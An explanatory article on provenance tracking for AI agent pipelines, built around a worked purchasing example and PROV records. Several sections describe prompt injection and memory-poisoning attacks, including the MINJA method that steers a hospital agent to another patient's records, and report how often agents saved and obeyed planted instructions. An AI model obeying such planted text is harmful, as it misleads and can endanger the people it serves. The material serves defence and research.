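# Provenance tracking for AI-generated data: tracing and quarantining what a bad datum has influenced

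## What provenance tracking is for, and the example used throughout

Provenance tracking means recording, for each piece of data, the earlier data that went into it, the step that produced it, and the person or program that ran the step. Database engineers have long kept such records, which they call lineage, to find the source of errors in their reports. Scientists keep them so that others can reproduce a computed result.

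Provenance tracking has a newer use in AI systems. Many of these systems pass text and numbers from one model call to the next, so a false figure that enters early can turn up later in a summary, a stored note, a decision or training data, often in quite different words. With a provenance record, an engineer can trace a bad result back to the figure behind it, then find everything else that figure may have influenced.

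### The parts of an AI pipeline

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Its context, or prompt, is everything it receives for one reply, such as instructions, a question and documents. An *agent* is a system that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps, acting on its surroundings through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs such as a search engine, a mailbox or an ordering system. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on hardening agents against attack, describes a cycle in which the model at each turn either calls a tool or writes its final answer, and whatever the tool returns is added to the context for the next turn. *Retrieval* looks up documents or stored notes relevant to the task and adds them to the context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*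 (2026) notes that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far to trust them.

Many agents also keep notes, summaries and skills between sessions in a *memory store*. The model writes most of these. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual loop. When new messages arrive, the software looks up related memories. The model reads both and writes new memories, which later lookups bring into new prompts. In one of the paper's runs, a model turned 2,795 conversation turns into 967 memories. Since the model reads old memories while it writes new ones, a mistake in one note can pass into the next without anyone repeating it.

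Here, an *artifact* is any stored piece of data in such a pipeline, from a web page to a model's answer, and a *bad datum* is an artifact that someone has found to be false or hostile. Some bad data come from the model itself, such as a *hallucination*, which is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Other bad data come from attackers. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because language models have trouble telling instructions from data. *CommandSans* (2025) separates the direct form, where the attacker alters the prompt, from the indirect form, where the attacker alters what a tool returns. Ignoring every instruction in a tool result is not a solution, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* gives the example of a message that asks for the code sent to the user's inbox.

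In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction in an agent's memory store. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas an agent may recall a poisoned memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

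### A purchasing decision

Suppose a firm needs a part that two suppliers, X and Y, both sell, and leaves the choice to an agent. The agent finds three documents, extracts what it needs from them, works out a cost, writes a summary and places an order. It also saves a note for next time. These are all the artifacts:

| Artifact | What it is | Direct inputs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Web page about X | none | X's defect rate is 2% (false: it is 20%); X is certified (true) |
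| D2 | Registry entry | none | X is certified |
| D3 | Price list | none | X costs 40 a unit; Y costs 45 per good unit |
| E1 | Defect rate | D1 | 2% |
| E2 | Certificate | D1 and, in a separate extraction, D2 | X is certified |
| E3 | Prices | D3 | 40 and 45 |
| C1 | X's cost per good unit | E1, E3 | 40.82 |
| S1 | Model's summary | C1, E2, E3 | Recommends X |
| M1 | Memory note | S1 | Buy this part from X |
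| O1 | Order | S1 | Sent to X |

The price list gives Y's price per good unit, which already accounts for defects. The agent has to calculate the equivalent price for X. If a share *d* of X's units is defective, the firm pays 40/(1 − *d*) per good unit. At a defect rate of 2%, that is 40/0.98 = 40.82, which is cheaper than Y. At the true rate of 20%, it is 40/0.80 = 50, so the agent should have chosen Y, which is cheaper by 5 per good unit.

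The two suppliers cost the same when 40/(1 − *d*) = 45, which is a defect rate of one in nine, or about 11.1%. If the true rate had been 8%, E1 and C1 would still have been wrong, but the order would have been right. A decision that used a false input may therefore be correct, so somebody has to check it.

### Following the graph

A *provenance graph* is a directed graph that links each artifact to the step that made it and the steps that used it. In the example, one arrow runs from D1 to the extraction step and another runs from that step to E1. For many purposes, one can leave out the steps and draw a single arrow from D1 to E1.

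The arrows have to mean influence. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing agent memory, draws an influence edge only where the system used one artifact to produce another. It links artifacts that are related in meaning with a separate kind of edge, used only for retrieval. For example, a note on another supplier's certificate may be close to E2 in a search index, but that is no reason to doubt the note when D1 turns out to be false.

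Suppose the parts arrive and one in five is faulty. A *backward trace* follows the graph from a bad output to its possible sources. From O1 it leads to S1, then to C1, E2 and E3, then to E1 and all three documents. That covers every artifact in the table except M1, but it doesn't show which one introduced the error. Someone still has to find out that the defect rate on D1 is false.

A *forward trace* runs the other way, from a bad datum to everything it may have influenced. Each artifact it reaches is a *descendant* of that datum. D1 has six descendants, E1, E2, C1, S1, M1 and O1. D1 and its descendants form the *affected set*, which contains seven of the ten artifacts. D2, D3 and E3 are outside it.

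Being in the affected set is only grounds for suspicion. E2 is in the set because one extraction read D1, but a second extraction found the same certificate in the registry, by a path that does not pass through D1. E2 is therefore the only descendant with *independent support*. S1 lacks it, even though E2 and E3 both fed into S1 and both are sound. A certificate and a price list do not justify choosing X over Y. That choice depends on the cost in C1, which is wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what counts as evidence for it. Its example is a false memory, which can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

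### Wrong data and hostile data

So far D1 is merely wrong, perhaps because somebody dropped a zero. Now suppose instead that X's sales staff chose the figure to win orders, and hid an instruction on the page for any AI assistant to remember X as the preferred supplier.

Microsoft (2026) describes an invented case very close to this one. A chief financial officer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that carries an instruction to recommend a particular cloud provider. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the officer asks an assistant to compare providers and signs a multi-year contract on its advice. In 60 days of real email traffic, Microsoft's researchers also identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence what assistants remember for promotional purposes. These were attempts, and their effect varied by assistant and over time. Kasabji told IT Pro that mainly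 security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning so far. This need not conflict with Microsoft's count, because every case in it involved an ordinary business promoting itself.

The forward trace is the same whether or not the bad datum was planted deliberately. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing an agent's state after a failure. The method traces a poisoned record, an outdated record and a summary that has drifted from its source in the same way, without using the label.

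Whether the false defect rate was a mistake or a lie affects what else to doubt. A typing error is little reason to doubt the certificate, but a lie is a good reason to doubt everything on the page and any other page that X could have written. Two websites that agree are not independent if the same party wrote both. In the hostile case, the registry can confirm E2 only because X does not control the registry. A hostile page can also have effects unrelated to the false figure. If the hidden line worked, M1 might hold a standing preference for X that remains after the defect rate is corrected.

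D1 is also awkward because it is partly false and partly true. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, tested procedures for cleaning a poisoned store. Every automatic procedure failed on one kind of entry, an otherwise legitimate memory with an instruction planted in it. Removing the instruction also destroyed the true fact beside it. The paper's recovery tool puts such entries in *quarantine* until a person has reviewed them. A quarantined artifact is kept for audit, but no step can retrieve or use it.

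The error may also begin inside the pipeline. Suppose D1 correctly gave 20% but the model that extracted the figure wrote 2%. Then E1 is the bad datum, the affected set shrinks to E1, C1, S1, M1 and O1, and the certificate is not in doubt. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) argues that an invented value can be detected because it has no valid provenance path back to the context that the model received. That holds only if the record is detailed enough. If the record shows only that the extraction step read D1 and wrote E1, it will look normal, and finding the error will require comparing the number with the page.

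### Why deleting the bad datum is not enough

In the example, deleting the saved copy of the false web page would still leave E1 at 2%, C1 at 40.82, and M1 in the memory store, where next quarter's purchasing run will find it. Searching the store for the false figure would not find M1, because the note contains no figures.

Ameur and colleagues give a household example. Alice tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. When Alice asks it to forget her message, the code remains in the summary, the fact and the profile entry. They tested this with planted secrets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 of 35 cases. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memory and the system made only the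 original messages unreadable, an attacker who held all the files could still recover 67 of 71 secrets. Ameur and colleagues were studying privacy, and the secrets were true, but a false defect rate would spread the same way.

Surveys of the field describe the same gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026) criticizes current systems for forgetting a record by editing one representation of it while the copies derived from it survive. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies compressed summaries, retrieval indices and propagated copies as the places where traces of the record remain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a retired source can also leave behind an executable skill, a stored procedure that the agent continues to run.

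Wiping the whole store would remove M1, but it would also remove every sound note the firm's agents have saved. Even deleting only M1 would leave the purchasing agent without the correct defect rate for X, which it needs. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents across 150 cases with a correct memory record, a corrupted one, and none. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information that the task required.

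O1 is no longer only the firm's data, because X has the order. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examined 319 situations in which an agent had already committed a wrong value to persistent state. Writing the correct value into the agent's history, as if the agent had already entered it, lowered the share of remaining targets that the agent got right to 44%, from 50% with the history left alone. In the example, that edit would be a log entry showing an order to Y while X is packing the goods.

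### Record, trace, withdraw, repair

Dealing with D1 properly takes four tasks. The first is to *record* what each step reads and writes while the pipeline runs, before anyone knows there is a problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues assume such a record in their repair method, and they warn that gaps in it cause the trace to miss contamination, while spurious links cause needless invalidation. If nobody recorded that M1 came from S1, no later trace from D1 will reach M1.

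Once the faulty parts arrive, someone has to *trace* backward from O1 until they find the false rate on D1, then forward from D1 to its six descendants.

The next task is to *withdraw* the affected set so that nothing can use it during the checking. Otherwise, another purchasing run could retrieve M1. *MEMOREPAIR* requires withdrawing every affected artifact before any repair starts. E2 can be restored as soon as someone confirms that the registry supports it.

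The last step is *repair*. The firm finds a reliable source for the defect rate, sets E1 to 20% and recomputes C1 as 50. The model rewrites S1, this time in favour of Y, and a new note replaces M1. O1 can't be recomputed, so somebody has to contact X and try to cancel the order, or send the parts back.

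## How far a bad datum spreads

In the purchasing example, one false figure reaches six other artifacts and changes an order. Not every bad datum spreads that far, because a later step may never retrieve it, or may retrieve it without being affected. A provenance graph shows where a bad datum could have had an effect, but finding out where it did requires an experiment or a recalculation.

Most experiments on AI pipelines use simulated attacks, which are convenient because an attacker's instruction is easy to recognise when it turns up again.

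### One altered input in a single run

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) studied errors closer to honest mistakes. It used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. A team of agents with different jobs, such as extraction, analysis and checking, worked on each task. The researchers ran each task on clean data, then again after altering only what the agents had extracted from the file, for example by swapping table columns or putting stray symbols into number cells. This gave 614 pairs of runs across three models, GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

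To compare two runs, they reduced each to a sequence of events, such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divided the total by the length of the longer sequence. A result of 0 means both runs took the same steps.

In 40.3% of the pairs, the altered run took a different route but ended with the same outcome as the clean run. In 39.9%, both the route and the outcome changed. In 15.3%, the altered run followed almost the same steps but reached a different answer, which Mazhar and colleagues call silent semantic corruption. The other 4.5% showed no change. The clean run may itself have been wrong, so 40.3% is not a rate of correct answers.

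In one spreadsheet task, symbols in the number cells caused a detour. The agents repeated calculations and checked facts, so the run took nine steps instead of three, but it reached the same result. In an image task with an added watermark, the same agents ran the same tools in the same order as without it, but the final list of fractions was missing entries.

The false defect rate in the purchasing example would probably cause a silent error. Both 2% and 20% are ordinary numbers, so the agent would extract, calculate, summarize and order in the same sequence with either. Monitoring for failed tool calls or unusual use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) would not help, because runs with silent errors use about as many tokens as clean runs, while runs that took a detour and recovered typically used 1.5 times as many. The provenance record in the experiment still showed which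 outputs had used the altered data.

A swapped column could come from either a bad scan or a model that misread the page. But the researchers inserted these errors themselves, so their figures show what happens after such an error, not how often models make one. The figures also depend on the setup. The share of detours with recovery was 48.6% for GPT-5-mini and 35.4% for LLaMA, and Mazhar and colleagues expect different rates with other arrangements of agents.

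### Planting a record in a shared memory

An error can last much longer if an agent saves it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack carried out only by sending the agent requests. The attack assumes that all users share one memory store, and that the agent handles each new request by looking up similar past ones and imitating them.

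Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it in its reasoning, looks up B and saves the whole exchange as a record of past work. The attacker then asks similar questions, each with less of the claim. The agent is now imitating its own earlier records, so it keeps looking up B even after the claim is gone. The store now holds an innocent question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve that record.

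Dong and colleagues tried this on three agents, which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to handle hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. In each test they mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions that mentioned the victim produced the result the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. On questions that didn't mention the victim, the agents did almost as well as before, except on the multiple-choice test, where the score fell by 10 points.

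Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these conditions were idealized, since a working system would already hold many sound records. They repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent with two smaller models. When the store was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the store already held six sound records, two of them about the victim, those rates fell to about 6% and 0%. The Llama agent still took in nearly all the poisoned records, but it probably followed the sound ones instead.

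Attack success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, because it was then more likely to retrieve the poisoned ones.

This was a small test, with one victim, one target and one question, although it tried 50 wordings of the attacker's claim. The attack was also weaker than the original. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues sent two to four malicious requests, while Dong and colleagues sent 15 to their hospital agent. Their agent found similar questions by counting differences in spelling, whereas the original compared meanings. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to poison, but they tested only six records.

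Dong and colleagues had also tested this, with mixed results. On one set of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as they raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. On another set, and in the shopping test, it stayed above 80%. They suggest the drop occurred because questions in the first set are short and similar across patients, so harmless records easily crowd out the malicious ones. Harmless records therefore seem to offer protection only when they are retrieved for the same questions as the malicious ones.

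### What agents choose to save

MINJA needs an attacker who can talk to the agent. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, considered attackers who can only put text where an agent will read it, as supplier X could with D1. They describe four ways for such text to get into long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
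- The agent follows a standing policy, such as saving whatever looks relevant.
- The agent condenses a long conversation and saves the result.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. In each one, an agent works on a task using a document, email, web page or other source that contains planted text. A second model then checks the agent's memory store for that text, verbatim or reworded. If the text is there, the researchers open a new session, ask about a related subject and check whether the planted text affects the response. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B.

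OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases, and 17% of those saved entries affected the later session. For Hermes the figures were 67% and 65%. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of attacks on Hermes worked from start to finish, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw checks its memory only when it calls a search tool.

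One type of attack in MPBench is especially relevant to D1. It consists of a false statement that looks worth saving, with no instruction, and a web page could contain such a statement by mistake. OpenClaw saved these statements in 8% of cases, and 6% of the saved ones had a later effect. Hermes saved 65%, and 42% of those had a later effect.

Filters for prompt injection often miss attacks that contain no suspicious wording. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns and 42.5% of those without.

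Besides using a single model, the benchmark is also limited by how it presented the planted text for email, web browsing and the chat service Slack. The researchers put the text beside the user's request and labeled it as untrusted external data. In practice, it would arrive through a tool call.

### Originals and copies

Neither MINJA nor MPBench separates the first poisoned entry from copies that the agent makes later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured both. They planted an instruction in a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks while they watched what it saved, retrieved and did. They tested five memory systems that store information in different forms, such as linked notes or extracted facts. The table gives results for an agent that used GPT-5.6-Luna and worked in one field throughout, such as banking or travel, over 3 to 35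 sessions:

| Memory system | Runs that saved the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 38% |

A later copy is an entry the agent wrote or rewrote in a session after the first exposure. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would not have been enough in those cases. When Yang and colleagues had a model refine the attack's wording for each memory system, the range rose to 37% to 63%.

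The table also shows how much a forward trace can overstate the damage. In A-MEM, nine out of ten later tasks retrieved the instruction, but only about one in five carried it out. A trace would mark every task that retrieved the instruction as affected, and an engineer would then have to find the ones where it made a difference.

Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, in runs that mixed several fields of work. Like Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, they found that this weakened the effect. No system carried out the instruction in more than 5% of later tasks, and Letta never did. But because each run contained many tasks, Memora's 5% rate still meant that the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

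### Delay and repetition

A test straight after the exposure can miss a planted memory. In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually and others waited for a trigger. Both kinds could seem normal when steps were tested individually and show only in later interactions. Behaviour could also get worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect, so a good result partway through does not prove that an attack has failed. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

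*MemoryDojo* gives some idea of how long an effect can last, with runs of up to 60 sessions. In four of the five systems, the planted instruction had less influence after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In Letta, which keeps part of its memory in the model's context in every session, the agent carried out the instruction in about 15% of tasks throughout.

A false memory can also appear better supported over time. *A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence for agent memory, addresses a cycle in which an agent acts on a false record and saves the outcome as a precedent for similar tasks. MINJA exploits much the same behaviour. Dash and colleagues warn that the same can happen with skills when an agent treats every run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the procedure is sound.

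In the purchasing example, next quarter's agent might read M1, order from X again and save a second note. The store would then hold two notes in favour of X, and an agent that read both might take the choice of X as settled. The second note adds no evidence, because both notes go back to D1 and nobody has checked the defect rate again. If the notes don't record where they came from, the agent can't tell them apart from two independent findings.

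### Errors in the scientific record

Biologists had this problem before AI agents existed. Experiments to find out what a protein does are slow, so databases often give a new protein the description of a known one with a similar sequence. *Modeling the Percolation of Annotation Errors in a Database of Protein Sequences* (Gilks et al., 2002) points out that the known protein's description may itself be a copy, and that it is generally impossible to tell from the database. One wrong description can therefore spread through a chain of proteins. In the paper's probabilistic model of such chains, repeated copying steadily lowers the database's quality. This result comes from the model and its assumptions, not from counting wrong entries in a real database.

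Medical researchers can trace errors more easily, because reviews cite the trials they use. In a *BMJ* study, Xu and colleagues (2025) in effect ran a large forward trace, searching Google Scholar and Scopus for work that cited any of 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews that had used data from these trials in their calculations. They could recalculate 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, each combining the results of several trials.

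Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the combined effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most sensitive. In addition, 157 guideline documents used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

Most of the meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and significance. The researchers could establish this only by recalculating each one. They could use citations to find candidate reviews, but a review can cite a trial without using its data, so they also had to identify which reviews had included the numbers.

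### How close the simulations are to real harm

The retracted trials affected published research and real guidelines. For AI agents, the evidence of harm outside the laboratory is much thinner.

The 50 promotional prompts that Microsoft found were only attempts, and the count doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought the wrong product as a result. Ready-made software does make it easy to add such prompts to a website. Microsoft also reports that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked when its researchers tried to reproduce them.

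*Hidden in Memory* (2026) provides evidence that commercial products can save false memories. The researchers took some attacks that had worked in simulation and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 out of 25 cases. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, this is not the success rate of a typical attack. Saving a false memory also does not by itself cause harm.

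The subject of the later request also makes a large difference. In the *Hidden in Memory* simulations where the attacker wanted the agent to take some action, models retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of requests on a closely related subject, but for only 13% to 18% of more distant ones. The second session in MPBench always includes a related question, and the MINJA tests always mention the victim. Ordinary users would ask about many other things, so these tests probably overstate how often a false memory would affect a real conversation.

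In other ways the simulations may understate the problem. They last for dozens of sessions at most, while a firm may keep a memory store for years. They also test only for one particular instruction or false claim, so they would miss other mistakes it caused the agent to make.

Real cases are also harder to recognise than experimental ones, where the researchers know what they planted. A firm that receives faulty parts has little reason to suspect a web page its agent read months earlier, unless it kept a record that connects the two.

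## What to record at each step

Scientific workflow systems have kept records of this kind since the early 2000s. In Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails, a scientist draws an analysis as a diagram in which each box is a program and each arrow shows data passing from one program to the next. The system then runs the programs and logs what happened.

### The plan and the run

The diagram sets out what should happen, and the log lists the programs that ran, the files and settings they received, and the results. These systems keep both because neither can replace the other. If an online database was down and the run used last week's copy instead, only the log will show it. But a step that never ran leaves no entry in the log, so a reader needs the diagram to notice that it is missing. VisTrails also keeps earlier versions of the diagram, so that a scientist can see how the analysis itself changed.

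In the purchasing example, suppose the firm's instructions tell the agent to confirm with a second source anything a supplier claims about itself, and the agent does this for the certificate but not for the defect rate. The log would look normal, since reading D1 and writing E1 are both ordinary steps. Somebody would have to compare the log with the instructions to notice the missing check.

An AI agent usually has no diagram to save. The model chooses its tool calls as it goes, so the full order of steps isn't known until the run ends. A firm can instead save, with version numbers, whatever shaped those choices: the instructions, the list of available tools, the code that calls the model, and any to-do list the model wrote for itself. If somebody reworded the instructions between July and October, that may explain why the two runs differed.

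### The W3C standard

In 2013, W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general format for provenance records. It has three types of thing. An *entity* is anything whose history someone might want to know, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program. This use of "agent" predates today's AI agents and also covers the firm's human buyer.

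Three relations do most of the work. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another. Here is the record for C1, the cost per good unit of supplier X, without times or name prefixes:

```
entity(E1)                                  the defect rate, 2%
entity(E3)                                  the prices, 40 and 45
entity(C1)                                  the cost, 40.82
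activity(calculation)
agent(purchasing-agent)

used(calculation, E1)
used(calculation, E3)
wasGeneratedBy(C1, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(C1, E1)
wasDerivedFrom(C1, E3)
wasAssociatedWith(calculation, purchasing-agent)
```

The last line makes the purchasing agent responsible for the calculation. Another relation, *actedOnBehalfOf*, could link the agent to the buyer who set it to work. All these relations point back in time, for instance from C1 to E1, so a forward trace has to follow them in reverse.

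The two *wasDerivedFrom* lines record that E1 and E3 influenced C1, whereas the rest of the record shows only that the calculation used them and produced C1. W3C illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Derivation requires some actual influence, and W3C leaves it to others to decide how to establish that. This is easy for C1, because its formula shows that it depends on the defect rate and on X's price of 40, but not on Y's price of 45, which is also in E3. S1, a model's summary of several inputs, has no such formula, so a cautious system would record everything the model received as *used* and leave open which inputs S1 was derived from.

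The standard also requires an entity to have some fixed aspects. In one of its examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. If X corrects its web page next week, the old and new versions should likewise have separate entries, because E1 derives only from the old one.

PROV treats a plan as an entity like any other, and a record can link it to the activity that was supposed to follow it. W3C suggests using this link to check whether a run did what somebody intended.

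### Prompts, responses and tool calls

A model call fits into PROV as an ordinary activity, but the standard has no agreed way to describe a prompt or a model's settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to describe both. It makes an AI agent a type of PROV agent and has separate activity types for running a tool and calling a model. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings, and generates a response, which the record attributes to the AI agent. When a tool relies on a model's response, the relation *wasInformedBy* links the tool run to the model call.

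Suppose a summarizing tool writes S1 by calling a model. The record would show that the tool used C1, E2 and E3, and that a particular model call informed it. From that call, an engineer can find the exact prompt and response. Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but Souza and colleagues point out that these logs are typically separate from the records of the rest of the workflow. With separate logs, an engineer could read the prompt behind S1 without finding the order that S1 led to.

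Their software extends Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific workflows. To record a tool, a developer adds one line above its code, and the software then stores the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. To record model calls, the developer wraps the object that contacts the model. The wrapper passes each prompt on and saves it with the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. A central service combines the messages from different machines into one database while the workflow is running. If a developer forgets the line or the wrapper, the software doesn't record that tool or those model calls.

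The trial involved a 3D printer for metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors at the printer measure each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent then reads the scores and chooses a setting by calling GPT-4o in the cloud. Each choice becomes an input to the next one, so one hallucination could affect the rest of the part. With everything in one graph, Souza and colleagues could answer questions such as these:

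- Which data led to a given decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- What options did the agent have for layer 2, and what reasons did it give for its choice?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later decisions did it feed into?
- Where did a piece of bad data come from, and where did it go?

To answer the first question, a query traces the decision back to the tool run that produced it, then to the scores, the predicted results and the previous layer's decision, and finally through the physics model to the sensor data. Answering the last question requires both a backward and a forward trace, which can start only after somebody has noticed that a decision was faulty.

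The researchers demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They didn't report how much the recording slowed the work or how many links it missed. Forward tracing is also difficult for the printer because each decision feeds the next. A print can have thousands of layers, and a trace from layer 2 reaches every decision after it, with no way to narrow them down from the graph.

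Flowcept includes an assistant that answers questions about the database in plain language. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes such an assistant, whose own tool and model calls are stored in the same format as the records it queries. This is useful because the assistant is also a language model and may get an answer wrong.

### A record for each type of step

For the purchasing agent, a full record needs roughly the following fields. Each column covers one of its steps:

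| | Model call that wrote S1 | Tool call that fetched D1 | Write that saved M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Run, step number, start and end time, responsible agent | The same | The same |
| Parents | C1, E2, E3 and the instructions, by identifier and hash | None for the page itself; the address came from a search result | S1, by identifier and hash |
| Exact input | The full prompt, with retrieved passages and tool definitions | Every argument sent to the tool | The text that the memory software received |
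| Software | Exact model version and sampling settings | Tool name and version | Version of the memory software; the model call that worded the note |
| Output | The full response and its hash | The page as it arrived, its hash, any error | The note, its hash, its place in the store, its version and the note it replaced |

A *content hash* is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and with a modern hash, changing even one character will in practice give a different one. With the hash and a saved copy of D1, an engineer can show which version the agent read. The web address alone isn't enough, because X could change the page without changing the address.

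The full prompt is worth recording even when the record lists all the parents. Software often shortens a long document to fit the model's context, so the model may never have received the part with the relevant figure. The prompt also contains text that isn't from any document, such as the wording around each input, which can affect the answer.

The record also needs the exact model version, because a firm may request a model by a general name and get whichever version the provider is running that day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging model calls, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. In its examples these are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". The sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next tokens. A higher *temperature*, for example, makes unlikely tokens more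 common. Some services also accept a *seed*, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same answer.

For each memory entry, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by Wang and colleagues, recommends recording the source type, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the evidence behind it, how the text was changed, a confidence level and the update history. It also recommends that memory stores distinguish what an agent observed from what it extracted, inferred or later revised. In the example, M1 is an inference, although "Buy this part from X" reads like a settled fact. If M1's record named S1 as its parent, next quarter's agent could follow the links back to D1.

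The survey also recommends recording each time the agent retrieves M1, including the query, the entries returned, their original sources and whatever those entries went on to affect. Without this record, investigators can't trace M1's influence beyond the memory store.

The order, O1, had an effect outside the firm, so its record should also include X's confirmation number, which the buyer will need in order to cancel.

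Two extractions found the certificate E2. In the survey's scheme, an artifact can have at most one generating step within a run, so the agent should save one result from each document and then a third that combines them. If it saved a single result with both documents as parents, nobody could tell whether the registry was enough by itself or whether the certificate needed both documents, so E2 would have to be checked again instead of being restored immediately.

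### What a link can mean

So far a link has meant little more than "this went into that". Wang and colleagues divide the links in an agent's history into nine relations, which fall into four families:

| Family | Relation | Meaning | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use | A step received an artifact | The calculation received E1 |
| | Generate | A step produced an artifact | The calculation produced C1 |
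| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected note replaces M1 |
| Content | Derive | One artifact's content is a reworked form of another's | The 2% in E1 came from D1 |
| Cause | Trigger | Something made a step happen at all | An error message leads to a second attempt |
| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Had S1 recommended Y, the order would have gone to Y |
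| Justification | Support | One artifact is good grounds for another | The registry entry supports the certificate |
| | Contradict | Two artifacts can't both be true | A test report gives X's defect rate as 20%, and E1 gives 2% |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an artifact unusable | After the test report, no step may rely on E1 |

Use, Generate and Derive come directly from PROV, and four others are stricter versions of PROV relations. Support and Contradict have no equivalent in PROV, which describes how things came about, not how their contents compare.

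A pair of artifacts can have a link from one family but not another. If the model misread 20% on the page as 2%, E1 would derive from D1, but D1 would not support it. If D1 gives 2%, it does support E1, even though the figure is false, because Wang and colleagues judge support by assuming that the source is right. A program that checked each extracted figure against its page would catch the misreading but not the supplier's lie. Catching the lie requires a link from another artifact, such as the test report.

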